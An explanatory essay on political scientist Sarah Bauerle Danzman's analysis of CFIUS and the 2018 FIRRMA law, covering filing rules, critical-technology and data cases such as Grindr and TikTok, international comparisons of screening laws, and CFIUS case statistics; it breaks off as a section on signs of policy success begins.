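# Sarah Bauerle Danzman on CFIUS, FIRRMA and the screening of foreign investment in technology

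## Who Sarah Bauerle Danzman is and how CFIUS works

Sarah Bauerle Danzman is a political scientist who studies how governments regulate foreign investment and weigh its benefits against national security risks. She is an associate professor of international studies at Indiana University Bloomington and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. From August 2019 to August 2020, she worked in the State Department's Office of Investment Affairs on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations. The Atlantic Council's *Sarah Bauerle Danzman* describes her role there as policy advisor and foreign investment security case analyst. She worked on cases before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. She arrived a year after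 Congress widened the committee's powers through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). She has since testified on investment policy before House and Senate committees.

Bauerle Danzman sets out most of her thinking on inbound screening, the government review of foreign investment coming into a country, in three works. In a 2021 book chapter, *Investment Screening in the Shadow of Weaponized Interdependence*, she asks whether CFIUS is an instrument of "weaponized interdependence", a state's use of its central position in global economic networks to coerce or spy on others. She concludes that it mostly is not, because CFIUS acts on one company and one transaction at a time, and its leverage comes from the size of the US market, which foreign buyers want to enter. "Balancing Risks", a 2023 chapter written with Gabriella Couloubaritsis, is about how governments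 define a security threat and how much evidence they need before acting. Her advice to Congress is in her written testimony of July 2025 to a House subcommittee, which the Atlantic Council published as *Dr. Sarah Bauerle Danzman testifies before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2025). The curriculum vitae that Bauerle Danzman (2025) posted in December also lists a book, *Merging Interests* (2019), on how domestic firms shape policy towards foreign investment, and several papers and testimonies on outbound investment, the flow of US money into foreign companies.

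### One deal, from filing to decision

If a privately owned foreign company agreed to buy a US firm that runs computer networks, some of them for federal agencies, CFIUS could review the deal simply because the buyer would control the firm. The committee may review a foreign takeover of any US business, in any sector and by a buyer from any country. Many other advanced economies allow review only in specified sectors, as Bauerle Danzman pointed out in a June 2023 article for the Atlantic Council. Since FIRRMA, the committee may also review certain non-controlling investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data (TID businesses).

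The two companies first work out whether they have to file, which most deals do not require. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), filing is mandatory when a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business, or when the TID business works with a critical technology that is subject to export controls. If the network firm has no such technology and no foreign government is backing the buyer, the companies can choose whether to file.

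Companies that do file can submit either a full written notice or a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists four possible answers to a declaration. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form and leave them to decide whether to file a notice. Both routes require a good deal of disclosure. Benjamin Joseloff, a lawyer who testified alongside Bauerle Danzman at the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025), said that the buyer has to disclose its ultimate owners, its business and its connections to other countries. The US company has to describe its technology, its government contracts and the location of its facilities.

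Once the committee accepts a written notice, it has 45 days to complete a review. The Treasury and a second agency lead the review, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis. The committee's nine members are the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. Bauerle Danzman considers this breadth important because officials with different policy concerns look at every deal. In the case of the network firm, they would want to know what damage someone with access to those federal networks could do, and how likely the buyer is to do it or help a third party do it.

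If concerns remain after 45 days, the committee can open an investigation, which lasts up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in "extraordinary circumstances". When a foreign government controls the buyer, or when the deal involves critical infrastructure, the committee investigates unless it has already determined that the deal will not impair national security.

Much of this time goes into bargaining over a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that the parties accept so that a risky deal can go ahead. The law allows the committee to seek such terms but does not require it to. For the network firm, they might include separate computer systems for the federal work, a government-approved security officer, limits on which employees may see sensitive information, and outside audits. The conditions have a territorial limit, which Bauerle Danzman illustrates in the 2021 chapter with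 a US company that collects its customers' biometric data. If its foreign acquirer used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in its overseas operations, CFIUS could forbid it to send the American data over that equipment but could not make it remove the equipment from the rest of its global business.

When the committee finds no unresolved concern, or the agreed terms resolve it, it "concludes all action" and the deal is clear. When time runs short, the parties often ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which requires the committee's approval. According to CFIUS, most withdrawals in 2025 came after the committee had told the parties that their deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Bauerle Danzman adds that parties may also refile because the committee is too short-staffed to finish in time. Because the legal time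 limits apply to each filing, a deal that is filed twice can take much longer. Lapses in federal funding during 2025 also suspended the deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

If no conditions would resolve the risk, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The ordinary timetable therefore allows 105 days from the start of the review. The president may suspend or prohibit the deal, or order the buyer to sell if it has already closed, but only after finding that there is credible evidence the foreign party might act to impair national security and that no other law offers an adequate remedy. The courts provide little further check because, as Bauerle Danzman explains, judges cannot review the substance of a CFIUS decision. But when Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind energy developer, sued after President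 Obama prohibited its investment in an Oregon wind farm in 2012, the suit could proceed on the claim that the government had denied the company due process. She thinks the case has made the committee more careful about procedure.

### Why companies file, and why they give up

Filing is voluntary, and many companies don't file, presumably because a review can end with their deal being prohibited. Those that do, particularly with very large or sensitive deals, file because clearance brings a "safe harbor", which means the government will not review the same transaction again. The exceptions are chiefly for parties that made a material misstatement or materially breached their mitigation agreement.

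A deal that the parties never filed has no such protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that it remains open to review indefinitely, and FIRRMA directed the committee to put more effort into finding such deals. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video platform Musical.ly in 2017. In October 2019, after Musical.ly had become part of TikTok, Senator Marco Rubio asked the Treasury to have CFIUS look into the purchase. A presidential order against it followed in 2020, but the government never enforced the order. For most buyers the danger is financial, because an owner who has to sell quickly, and only to a buyer CFIUS finds acceptable, will probably have to take a steep discount. Four of the seven presidential prohibitions that Bauerle Danzman counted in her 2021 chapter required a divestiture.

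By August 2026 the number of prohibitions had reached 11, which is few for a committee more than 50 years old. That number understates the committee's power, because most parties abandon a deal once CFIUS tells them it has found a risk that no conditions can resolve. Bauerle Danzman attributes this to a wish to avoid publicity. Officials may not discuss a case while it is before the committee, whereas a presidential order is public and names the companies. She gives the example of Ekso Bionics, a US company that announced in May 2020 that it would end a joint venture with a Chinese investment firm after CFIUS had reportedly reached such a finding. Ekso's announcement meant that withdrawing did not keep the matter private, but it did spare both companies a presidential order. Publicity is probably not the only reason parties withdraw. Some dislike the conditions on offer, and others presumably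 expect the president to follow the committee's advice.

Confidentiality also limits what anyone outside the government can know about CFIUS's reasoning. Bauerle Danzman told the House Committee on Financial Services in 2025 that she was not privy to the negotiations in current cases. Her account of how CFIUS behaves draws on the year she spent inside it and, for the period since, on public statistics and what companies and presidents choose to disclose.

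### From 1975 to FIRRMA

An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, amid concern about Japanese purchases of US companies with defense business. In 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates had tried to buy the commercial operations of six US ports, Congress established the committee itself in law. Throughout these years CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control.

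By 2018 Chinese investors were reaching US technology by routes that involved no such control. Hanke (2021), who had worked on drafting FIRRMA as an aide to its author, Senator John Cornyn, described two of them in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Venture investors with Chinese backing took minority stakes in young technology companies, which gave them access to trade secrets and key staff but not control. Other Chinese companies formed overseas joint ventures with US partners, who shared their know-how as part of the arrangement, so the Chinese companies gained an industrial capability without buying a US business. FIRRMA dealt with the minority stakes and left the joint ventures to export controls.

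Hanke cites a January 2018 Defense Department report which found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all US venture deals between 2015 and 2017, in fields such as artificial intelligence, robotics and gene editing. That figure is a share of deals and doesn't measure how much technology reached China. But CFIUS did have a jurisdictional problem. Brian Reissaus, its senior career official from 2018 to 2023, recalled at the 2025 hearing that the committee had been seeing more and more transactions that raised security risks but fell outside its jurisdiction. Hanke and Reissaus both worked on the law, so neither is a disinterested witness to the need for it, but they saw the problem from different branches of government.

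Cornyn argued for FIRRMA on the grounds that China had turned investment into a weapon. Bauerle Danzman also takes the danger from China seriously. Her 2025 testimony includes China's size, its resources and its wish to challenge US interests among the problems that markets will not solve on their own. But she puts openness first, telling the subcommittee that a largely open, market-driven economy is a key source of American innovation, prosperity and military strength, and that keeping it open should therefore be "a core national security priority". The reasoning is that open markets direct capital to where it is most productive, which keeps US companies at the technological frontier, and that US military power depends on having companies there. If that is right, blocking a harmless investment makes the country somewhat less secure as well as somewhat poorer, and whoever wants the restriction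 should have to justify it.

Congress accepted much the same premise while expanding the committee's powers. In the 2021 chapter, she notes that FIRRMA's preamble begins with the economic benefits of foreign investment and cites a 1954 speech in which President Eisenhower tied American military power to an open investment climate. She goes further, concluding that a CFIUS with authority to reshape global supply chains would probably make the United States less secure, because it would hamper the industries behind the country's technological lead. In her testimony, she does not estimate how much openness adds to military strength. She concedes that the size of many of the threats and the cost of the remedies remain very uncertain, and she asks Congress to subject investment restrictions to regular cost-benefit analysis.

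## Which technology deals the 2018 law brought under review

FIRRMA's main provisions came into effect on February 13, 2020, according to CSIS's *TikTok Is Running out of Time*, a commentary from a Washington think tank. Since then the committee has been able to review a non-controlling investment if the US company is a TID business and the investor gains at least one of three things along with its shares:

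- a seat on the board as a member or observer, or the right to nominate someone to one
- access to important technical information that the company keeps private
- a part in substantive decisions about the company's sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

The rule depends on these rights and not on the size of the stake, so it covers an investor with 2 percent and an observer seat but not one with 9 percent and none of the rights. Observers cannot vote, but they attend the meetings where a young company discusses what its technology can and can't yet do. Financial results do not count as technical information, so a passive shareholder may receive them. The rule also does not cover foreigners who invest in an American-run venture fund, provided they have no control over the fund's decisions and no access to technical information from the companies it backs.

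### When the parties have to file

The parties must file at least 30 days before closing in two situations. The first is when a foreign government holds 49 percent or more of an investor that is buying 25 percent or more of a TID business. The second is when the US company makes, designs, tests or develops a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor, or to anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the investor. The second rule covers both takeovers and minority stakes that carry one of the three rights.

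The technology rule therefore depends on where the investor comes from. Suppose a company needed a license to send its chip designs to China but not to Germany. A Chinese investor who wanted an observer seat on the company's board would have to file with CFIUS, while a German investor could choose whether to file. CFIUS could review either deal.

Qualifying investors from a few "excepted states" are exempt from mandatory filing, and CFIUS cannot review their non-controlling investments, though it can still review their takeovers. Bauerle Danzman listed the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada in her 2021 chapter, and New Zealand joined them in 2022. To qualify, a company must also meet requirements on the nationality of its directors and main shareholders, so registering in London is not enough. Bauerle Danzman sees the list as an incentive for other governments to build strong screening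 systems, but she doubted that enough of them would do so and also agree with Washington about which deals are risky.

### Why the export control lists matter

Congress based FIRRMA's definition of critical technologies mostly on existing export control lists, chiefly the US Munitions List, which covers weapons, and much of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Kilcrease (2024) told a Senate committee in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* that the definition had little practical effect while CFIUS could review only takeovers, but that after FIRRMA it helped determine which minority stakes CFIUS could review and which deals the parties had to file. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has written with Bauerle Danzman on outbound investment.

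A companion law on export controls was supposed to keep the definition up to date by requiring the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies, which would then count as critical. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum computing. In October 2020 it announced controls on six much narrower items, such as software for one step in making advanced chips. It never produced a separate list of foundational technologies, and in 2022 it said it would stop distinguishing them from emerging ones. Some of the delay came from the law, which requires the department to seek public comment and to consider whether other countries have the technology and how a control would affect American research. The department also preferred to agree on controls with allies first.

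Advanced AI chips got onto the lists by a different route. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted their export to China on grounds that included regional stability, and items that it controls for that reason count as critical technologies. When it revised the rule a year later, it set the main threshold at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. A start-up designing a faster data center chip is working on a critical technology even before it makes the chip, while a start-up designing a small chip for doorbell cameras probably isn't. The filing rule depends on whether an export needs a license, so the government's willingness to license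 some advanced chips for sale in China makes no difference.

Companies that develop AI models are harder to classify. Kilcrease told the senators in January 2024 that export controls on AI were "largely confined to AI chips", so labs and start-ups that used other companies' chips would probably not count as critical technology businesses. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a control on the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Without such a control, an AI company in late 2026 is a TID business only if it qualifies in another way, such as by designing its own advanced chips or holding enough sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review any foreign takeover of an AI company, whether or not it is a TID business.

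### An invented example: a start-up that designs AI chips

Suppose a US start-up is designing a data center chip well above the export control threshold, and a privately owned Chinese company is interested in the same business. The Chinese company could buy the start-up, take a stake in it or set up on its own.

| What the Chinese company does | Can CFIUS review it? | Is filing required? |
|---|---|---|
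| Buys the start-up outright | Yes, as a foreign takeover | Yes, because exporting the chip technology to the buyer would need a license |
| Buys 8 percent and gets an observer seat | Yes, as a non-controlling investment in a TID business | Yes, for the same reason |
| Buys 8 percent with none of the three rights | No | No |
| Builds its own chip plant in the United States | No, unless the land itself is sensitive, for example because it is close to a listed military site | No |

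State ownership of the Chinese company would not change these answers. An 8 percent stake is well below the 25 percent threshold for government-backed investors, and the technology rule already requires a filing for the takeover and the observer seat. The answers would change if the chip were too weak to count as critical technology and the start-up was not a TID business for some other reason. CFIUS could not then review the 8 percent stake, even with the observer seat. It could still review the takeover, but the parties would not have to file.

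If the start-up later gave the passive investor an observer seat or access to unpublished designs, CFIUS could review that change in the investor's rights.

### The gaps that Congress left

Bauerle Danzman's 2021 chapter still describes filing as "largely voluntary", even though FIRRMA made some filings mandatory. She notes that companies filed 229 notices in 2018, when foreign investors made 1,233 acquisitions of US businesses, or about 19 notices for every 100 acquisitions. But most of FIRRMA had not yet taken effect in 2018, and the caseload has since grown. Kilcrease reports 286 notices and 154 declarations for 2022, roughly double the number of transactions before the law. Neither set of figures measures how many unfiled deals were risky. Some deals, such as a foreign company's purchase of a restaurant chain, give neither the buyer nor CFIUS much reason to want a filing.

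She also argues that the largest gaps in CFIUS's jurisdiction are deliberate. The committee has no authority over purchases of businesses that operate only in other countries. It also cannot review greenfield investment. She gives the example of a Chinese company with government ties that wants to build a semiconductor plant in the United States. By her account, security hawks have repeatedly asked Congress for power over greenfield investment and power to stop acquisitions that would harm the economy. Some wanted to ban investment from certain countries. Each time they lost to people who argued that such powers would undermine open markets.

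One security argument for treating a new plant differently from an acquisition is that the investor does not get control of an existing American company or its secrets. Bauerle Danzman notes that if the plant needed sensitive US technology, export controls might still prevent the transfer. FIRRMA made one exception by letting CFIUS review certain purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites, even when there is no business on the land. The Treasury added dozens of bases to the list of these sites in 2024.

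### Personal data: Grindr and TikTok

A company can also be a TID business because of the personal data it holds. Honigman's *Understanding National Security Implications of Sensitive Data*, a law firm's guide to the rules, puts the main threshold at data on one million people. Past customers count if the company still keeps their data. The data must also be of a listed kind, such as health, financial, biometric or location data. Genetic test results count regardless of how many people they cover. Following industry security standards does not automatically exempt a company from review.

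In the two data cases that Bauerle Danzman has discussed at most length, a Chinese company had bought the whole business, so neither depended on this rule. One is Grindr, a gay dating app, which she and Geoffrey Gertz, then a Brookings fellow, discussed in Brookings' *Is it a threat to US security that China owns Grindr* (2019). Beijing Kunlun Tech bought 60 percent of Grindr in 2016 and the rest in early 2018. In March 2019 it emerged that the US government was demanding that Kunlun sell.

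Bauerle Danzman and Gertz thought the concern was reasonable. Someone with access to Grindr's data could blackmail the US officials and government contractors who used the app, which also recorded where they were. Because CFIUS's reasons are confidential, Bauerle Danzman and Gertz had to rely on press reports to infer the importance of data. They concluded that the committee was taking a broader view of national security. They also noted that Kunlun had paid only about $245 million and had already completed the purchase, which suggested that CFIUS was now prepared to pursue small deals after they had closed.

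In a September 2020 article, available on the political science site Good Authority, Bauerle Danzman discussed three concerns about TikTok. Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over data on some 100 million American users, the recommendation algorithm might have military uses, and there was evidence that the app censored material to suit the Chinese government. President Trump had issued two orders that August, one under emergency economic powers to block transactions with TikTok and one under the CFIUS law to make ByteDance sell. Bauerle Danzman called the parallel processes duplicative and thought they might reflect disagreement inside the administration. China had meanwhile imposed export controls that made it illegal to sell the algorithm to an American company.

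At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *TikTok on the Clock*, in November 2020, Bauerle Danzman said that CFIUS was "being asked to do too much" and put a comprehensive data privacy law first on her list of remedies. She argued that CFIUS should be a last resort and that clear rules for everyone are better for investors than case-by-case decisions. She still considered TikTok a danger, and when an audience member asked about having it on a phone, she said, "Don't do it." To address propaganda by companies that a foreign government influences but does not own, she suggested strengthening the law on the registration of foreign agents.

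Grindr's conduct after its sale supports Bauerle Danzman's argument about privacy law. Kara-Pabani and Sherman (2021), in *How a Norwegian Government Report Shows the Limits of CFIUS Data Reviews*, reported that the app was still sharing data widely, including with a company in China. Forcing out a Chinese owner does not stop the next owner from passing on the data. Kilcrease likewise complains that CFIUS has become a "tool of convenience" for data security, since it can protect only the data of companies that happen to receive foreign investment. Bauerle Danzman pursued the subject in a 2021 paper for the American Society of International Law, "National Security, Investment Review, and Sensitive Data". She also wrote a 2022 Harvard Business School teaching case on TikTok with Jeremy Friedman and David Lane.

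### The argument over widening the law again

In her July 2025 testimony, Bauerle Danzman asked Congress not to expand CFIUS's authority further to deal with "broad national interest concerns". She wanted investment screening "contained" to a narrow set of clear security risks, because overregulation would reduce investment and with it jobs and innovation.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wants almost the opposite. In its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), filed in March, ITIF called for a new FIRRMA that would be tougher on China. CFIUS would consider threats to industries that matter for economic competitiveness, and it would review Chinese investors' new establishments and expansions in the United States as well as their acquisitions. ITIF points out that Baidu and Huawei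 have done research in the United States without having to acquire a company, and argues that this helps China compete with the United States. It also wants to require CFIUS approval for the joint ventures that American companies enter in order to sell in China, but only if the European Union, Japan and South Korea adopt similar rules. Otherwise, it concedes, American companies would lose sales to foreign competitors.

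ITIF is right that the law leaves a gap for greenfield investment, but its description of the rest of the law is less reliable. It asks for coverage of venture capital investments as if CFIUS could review only acquisitions, though FIRRMA already covers venture stakes that carry certain kinds of access in a TID business. It also says the law treats all countries alike and proposes a "white list" of approved nations, without mentioning the excepted states. Bauerle Danzman warns against the kind of competitiveness test ITIF proposes, because it would let the government stop a deal that posed no security risk.

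Kilcrease makes a narrower proposal, that Congress add a category of "technologies controlled for investment purposes" to the definition of critical technologies and give CFIUS a year to decide what belongs in it. Her main example is advanced AI. Export controls govern access to a technology, but an investor in an AI lab might also influence how the lab develops its systems and guards against their misuse. She thinks CFIUS should be able to review that influence even if the lab's technology is not on an export control list, and she would aim the new power at investors from competitor nations.

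Kilcrease's idea is harder to reject on Bauerle Danzman's terms. One of her tests of a successful policy is that risky transactions consistently fall under some authority's jurisdiction, and a Chinese investment that comes with an observer seat at an AI lab might fall under none. Her testimony did not address the idea. At the 2020 panel, however, she said officials were already thinking about dual-use technology more broadly than was helpful and needed to ask which technologies the government could actually contain. Benjamin Joseloff, the lawyer who testified with her in 2025, wanted Congress to look at the definition for another reason. He said companies were paying for export control analysis of products they do not export, just to find out whether they had to file.

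Under President Trump's America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 2025, the administration would "strengthen CFIUS' authority over greenfield investments" and restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, according to the passages that the subcommittee's chairman read out at the 2025 hearing. When a representative asked Bauerle Danzman about the memorandum's limits on cross-border investment, she warned about outbound restrictions and did not discuss greenfield investments.

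Brian Reissaus, the former senior CFIUS official, replied most directly to those who want a wider law. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that, with Chinese investment in the United States now negligible, any expansion would probably fall disproportionately on harmless investors, and the extra cases could leave CFIUS with less time to examine each one. He now advises a law firm, Freshfields, but said he was speaking only for himself. His argument is strongest against an expansion that covers investors from every country. Kilcrease and ITIF both want to concentrate on China or on competitor nations more generally, which would spare most friendly investors but, at current levels of Chinese investment, would also catch few deals. Even then, funds with investors from many countries would have to work out whether the new rules applied to them.

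A presidential memorandum cannot give CFIUS power over greenfield plants, because the limit is in the statute, which only Congress can change. In March 2026, more than a year after the memorandum, ITIF still described new establishments and expansions as outside the committee's reach. By then Congress had legislated on outbound investment, in the defense authorization act of December 2025, and the House had passed a bill to seat the Agriculture Secretary on the committee for farm-related deals. That bill would not change which deals the committee can review.

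The Treasury's stated priorities are closer to Bauerle Danzman's advice than to ITIF's. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026) reports that the goals set out in January by Chris Pilkerton, the assistant secretary responsible for CFIUS, include keeping national security as the committee's core mission. The administration has since discussed a "Board of Investment" with China, but Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the idea is still undefined and that the existing statute applies unless the law changes. Under current law, the Chinese company in the example could still build its chip plant without CFIUS review, as long as it chose a site outside the committee's jurisdiction.

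## How CFIUS judges a deal, and whether the screening works

CFIUS judges a deal by its threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the chance that the buyer would exploit its position. The vulnerability is whatever in the business it could exploit, such as secret designs or a network that federal agencies use. The consequence is the damage to national security if it did. Brian Reissaus, the former senior CFIUS official, told the House Committee on Financial Services that the law requires credible evidence of all three.

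In the hypothetical case of the AI chip start-up, the threat would depend on the Chinese buyer's ties to its government and military. The vulnerability would be the unpublished designs, and the consequence might be better processors for Chinese weapons. If the buyer were German, the vulnerability would be the same, but the buyer would probably pose little threat. A Chinese company with military ties that bought a restaurant chain might find nothing to exploit.

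Nobody can measure these things precisely. In their 2023 chapter *Balancing Risks*, Bauerle Danzman and Couloubaritsis point out that every deal involves different actors and weaknesses, so officials have no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Most of what governments call risk is really uncertainty. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on which harms the law lets officials consider and how sure they have to be.

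### How the American test compares with others

Bauerle Danzman and Couloubaritsis compared the legal wording that 27 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, use to justify blocking an investment. They ranked each law by its standard of breadth (how wide a range of harms a government may cite) and its standard of evidence (how likely a harm must be).

Finland's law is narrow, covering matters such as national defense, border security and security of supply. Japan's also covers harm to "the smooth management of the economy". Laws also differ in the evidence they require. Australia can stop a deal that is "contrary to the national interest" without meeting any threshold of probability, while Austria has to show an "actual, serious danger". The Czech standard is in between, covering deals "capable of" compromising security. Classifying countries by both scope and evidence gives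 four types.

| Type | Range of harms | Evidence required | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Interveners | Narrow | Low | Czech Republic, Estonia, Mexico, Netherlands |
| FDI Boosters (FDI is foreign direct investment) | Narrow | High | Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Slovenia, Spain |
| Economic Securitizers | Broad | Low | Australia, Canada, France, Italy, New Zealand |
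| Tech Leaders | Broad | High | Germany, Hungary, Japan, Poland, Portugal, Slovak Republic, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

The United States is in the second-highest of four groups on both scales. Bauerle Danzman and Couloubaritsis see Tech Leaders as countries that would rather be FDI Boosters but have advanced industries that rivals want to acquire. These countries have reluctantly widened the range of harms to cover technology, and they try to make up for it by still demanding good evidence.

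The categories are only approximate. They depend on the wording of the laws alone, so Hungary and Portugal count as Tech Leaders, and some of the coding is debatable. The chapter's appendix quotes both the French and the German law as covering deals "likely to" harm public order or security, yet France is in a lower evidence group than Germany. The American test could also be read differently, because the president needs credible evidence only that the buyer *might* act to impair national security, a lower bar than "likely". A government may also use less power than it has. Italy's law is broad, but Italy has blocked few deals.

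The comparison uses PRISM, a dataset of investment screening laws that Bauerle Danzman built with Sophie Meunier, a political scientist at Princeton. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier (2023), in *Mapping the Characteristics of Foreign Investment Screening Mechanisms*, describe how they coded the laws of all 38 OECD countries from 2007 to 2021. They recorded seven features:

- the sectors and activities that a government can review
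- the size of deal or stake that triggers a review
- any special treatment of investors that foreign governments own
- whether the government also applies an economic benefit test
- which deals need approval in advance
- the powers to monitor and punish
- the agencies that take part

At least two people coded each law. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier chose not to combine the features into a single score, because it is hard to tell from a law's text how much investment it will stop. Over the period, more countries adopted screening, and the laws came to cover more sectors and smaller deals. PRISM contains no individual transactions, so researchers have to combine it with other data to study the laws' effects.

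### Why technology lowers the bar for evidence

Bauerle Danzman and Couloubaritsis doubt that Tech Leaders can keep demanding strong evidence. If a foreign owner of a port or a power grid turns out to be hostile, the government can force a sale, which ends most of the danger. But a buyer that has learned how to make an advanced chip keeps that knowledge after a forced sale. Because much of the harm happens when the technology is transferred, a government that waits for proof of bad intent will often act too late.

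Commercial technology makes this harder because the same product can have civilian and military uses. The chapter's examples are five-nanometer chips, which can go into a phone or a precision-guided missile, and advanced flash memory, which can go into a personal computer or an AI system for mass surveillance. The buyer's stated commercial purpose may be genuine, but that doesn't settle whether the deal is a security risk. Officials face deals in which harm is unlikely but would be severe, and a test based on whether harm is likely would let those deals through.

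The chapter uses Germany as its example of a country that lowered its standard. In June 2020 the Bundestag replaced a test of "immediate danger" to security or public order with one of "likely to affect", and extended it to the security of other EU members. The government said it was aligning German law with the EU's screening regulation, although the regulation did not require members to adopt its strictest wording. The explanatory text also said that a deal involving critical technology could justify a ban even without a pronounced connection to traditional security interests.

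Under the old test, the government sometimes had to buy shares. The same month, it announced that its development bank would take a 23 percent stake in the vaccine developer CureVac to prevent a foreign takeover. It had not been able to do that in 2016, when the Chinese company Midea bought the robot maker Kuka. In April 2022, under the new test, the government blocked the Chinese group Aeonmed's purchase of the ventilator maker Heyer Medical, two years after the purchase took place.

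Heyer is an awkward example of the problem with technology, because the economy ministry said it wanted Germany to be able to make its own ventilators, and a forced sale can protect a factory but not a secret. The proposal to the cabinet also cited "serious danger", which sounds more like the old test than the new one. The argument that know-how cannot be recovered is persuasive, but the German case mainly shows that a government under several pressures at once relaxed its test. CFIUS could also relax its standard in practice without a change in the law, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

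### Market power, not weaponized interdependence

In her 2021 chapter, Bauerle Danzman described the power the United States exercises when CFIUS stops a deal as market power, since it depends on how much foreign companies want to buy into American business. A small country that made the same demands would lose many buyers. Weaponized interdependence, a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, depends instead on a central place in a network, as American influence over international payments does.

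Part of Bauerle Danzman's argument is that CFIUS has limited authority. It has to identify a specific national security risk arising from a specific transaction. It cannot block a deal to advance foreign policy, or because foreign ownership of infrastructure might become a problem one day.

She then described a weaponized CFIUS, which would weigh the economic and technological benefits of a deal as well as its security risks. It would impose conditions on a buyer's business worldwide, perhaps making companies choose between the American market and investors from hostile states. It would also need allies to apply similar rules. Otherwise a company from a friendly country could buy an American firm, take the technology home, and then be sold to a Chinese-linked buyer. She thought American companies would lobby hard against such a system, and that allies would not trust Washington with it if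 they had seen the United States abuse its position elsewhere.

She acknowledged that CFIUS can work defensively, by keeping a rival from gaining control of a network it could later use for coercion or surveillance. That seems right, and it makes the distinction less sharp than the chapter's main claim suggests, because preventing China from acquiring choke points is a way of competing over them, even if CFIUS proceeds one company at a time.

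### What the case numbers show

Bauerle Danzman also cited statistics, reasoning that the United States would intervene often if it were using CFIUS to reshape global networks. From 2005 to 2018 the committee reviewed 1,876 notices and cleared 1,452 of them, or 77 percent. From 2006 to 2018 it cleared 168 deals with mitigation agreements or other conditions, while parties abandoned 114. In no year did conditions, abandonments and presidential decisions together affect more than 5 percent of foreign takeovers of US companies.

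Two of the chapter's summary figures do not match its table. Notices rose from 64 in 2005 to 229 in 2018, an increase of 258 percent, not the 358 percent the chapter states. The share of takeovers affected averaged about 2 percent a year, not 3 percent, which slightly strengthens her case. The 77 percent clearance rate probably understates how many deals got through, because a deal that the parties withdraw and refile, and that CFIUS then clears, counts as two notices but only one clearance.

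The low numbers are better evidence of how the committee usually acted than of its purpose. A government could control an important network by blocking a few well-chosen deals, and most foreign takeovers have nothing to do with such networks. The numbers also leave out deals that nobody proposed because they expected CFIUS to object. They do show that the committee usually looked for a way to approve a deal, since the law did not require it to offer conditions and it offered them more often than deals collapsed.

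The annual report that CFIUS published in August 2026 allows a comparison with the last year in her table.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 229 | 207 |
| Investigations | 158 | 114 |
| Cleared with mitigation | 29 | 15 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 10, of which 3 for commercial reasons |
| Presidential decisions | 1 | 2 |

CFIUS also assessed 140 declarations, which were not generally available in 2018. These brought its caseload to 347. *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that this was the first increase since 2022. The 2025 outcomes are incomplete because parties refiled 14 of that year's notices in 2026.

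Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm alert, describes 2025 as a year of "growing enforcement powers". It reports more abandoned deals than in 2024 and mitigation steady at 12 percent of notices, a figure that includes temporary measures and conditions on abandoned deals. Deals that went ahead under a mitigation agreement were 7 percent of notices, compared with almost 13 percent in 2018. So CFIUS may have been tougher in 2025 than the year before, but it intervened in a smaller share of deals than at the end of the period Bauerle Danzman covers.

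The two presidential decisions were orders to sell US businesses. CFIUS does not name the companies, but they were presumably Jupiter Systems and a former Emcore chip business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter, which it had bought in 2020 and which makes video display systems for control rooms. The Justice Department later went to court to enforce the order, according to Dechert. In January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo, which a Chinese citizen controls, to sell the chip design and manufacturing business it had bought from Emcore for about $3 million in 2024.

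Suirui had owned Jupiter for five years and HieFo had owned the chip business for well over a year, so either buyer had plenty of time to learn the technology if it wanted to. The orders illustrate Bauerle Danzman and Couloubaritsis's point about irreversible transfer, but the problem here seems to have been the late review, which a lower standard of evidence would not have fixed.

### Six signs of success

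In her 2025 testimony to Congress, Bauerle Danzman listed six signs that would show investment policy was working. She did not rate policy against them, and some also apply to outbound investment. For inbound screening, the public record partly shows whether these signs are present.

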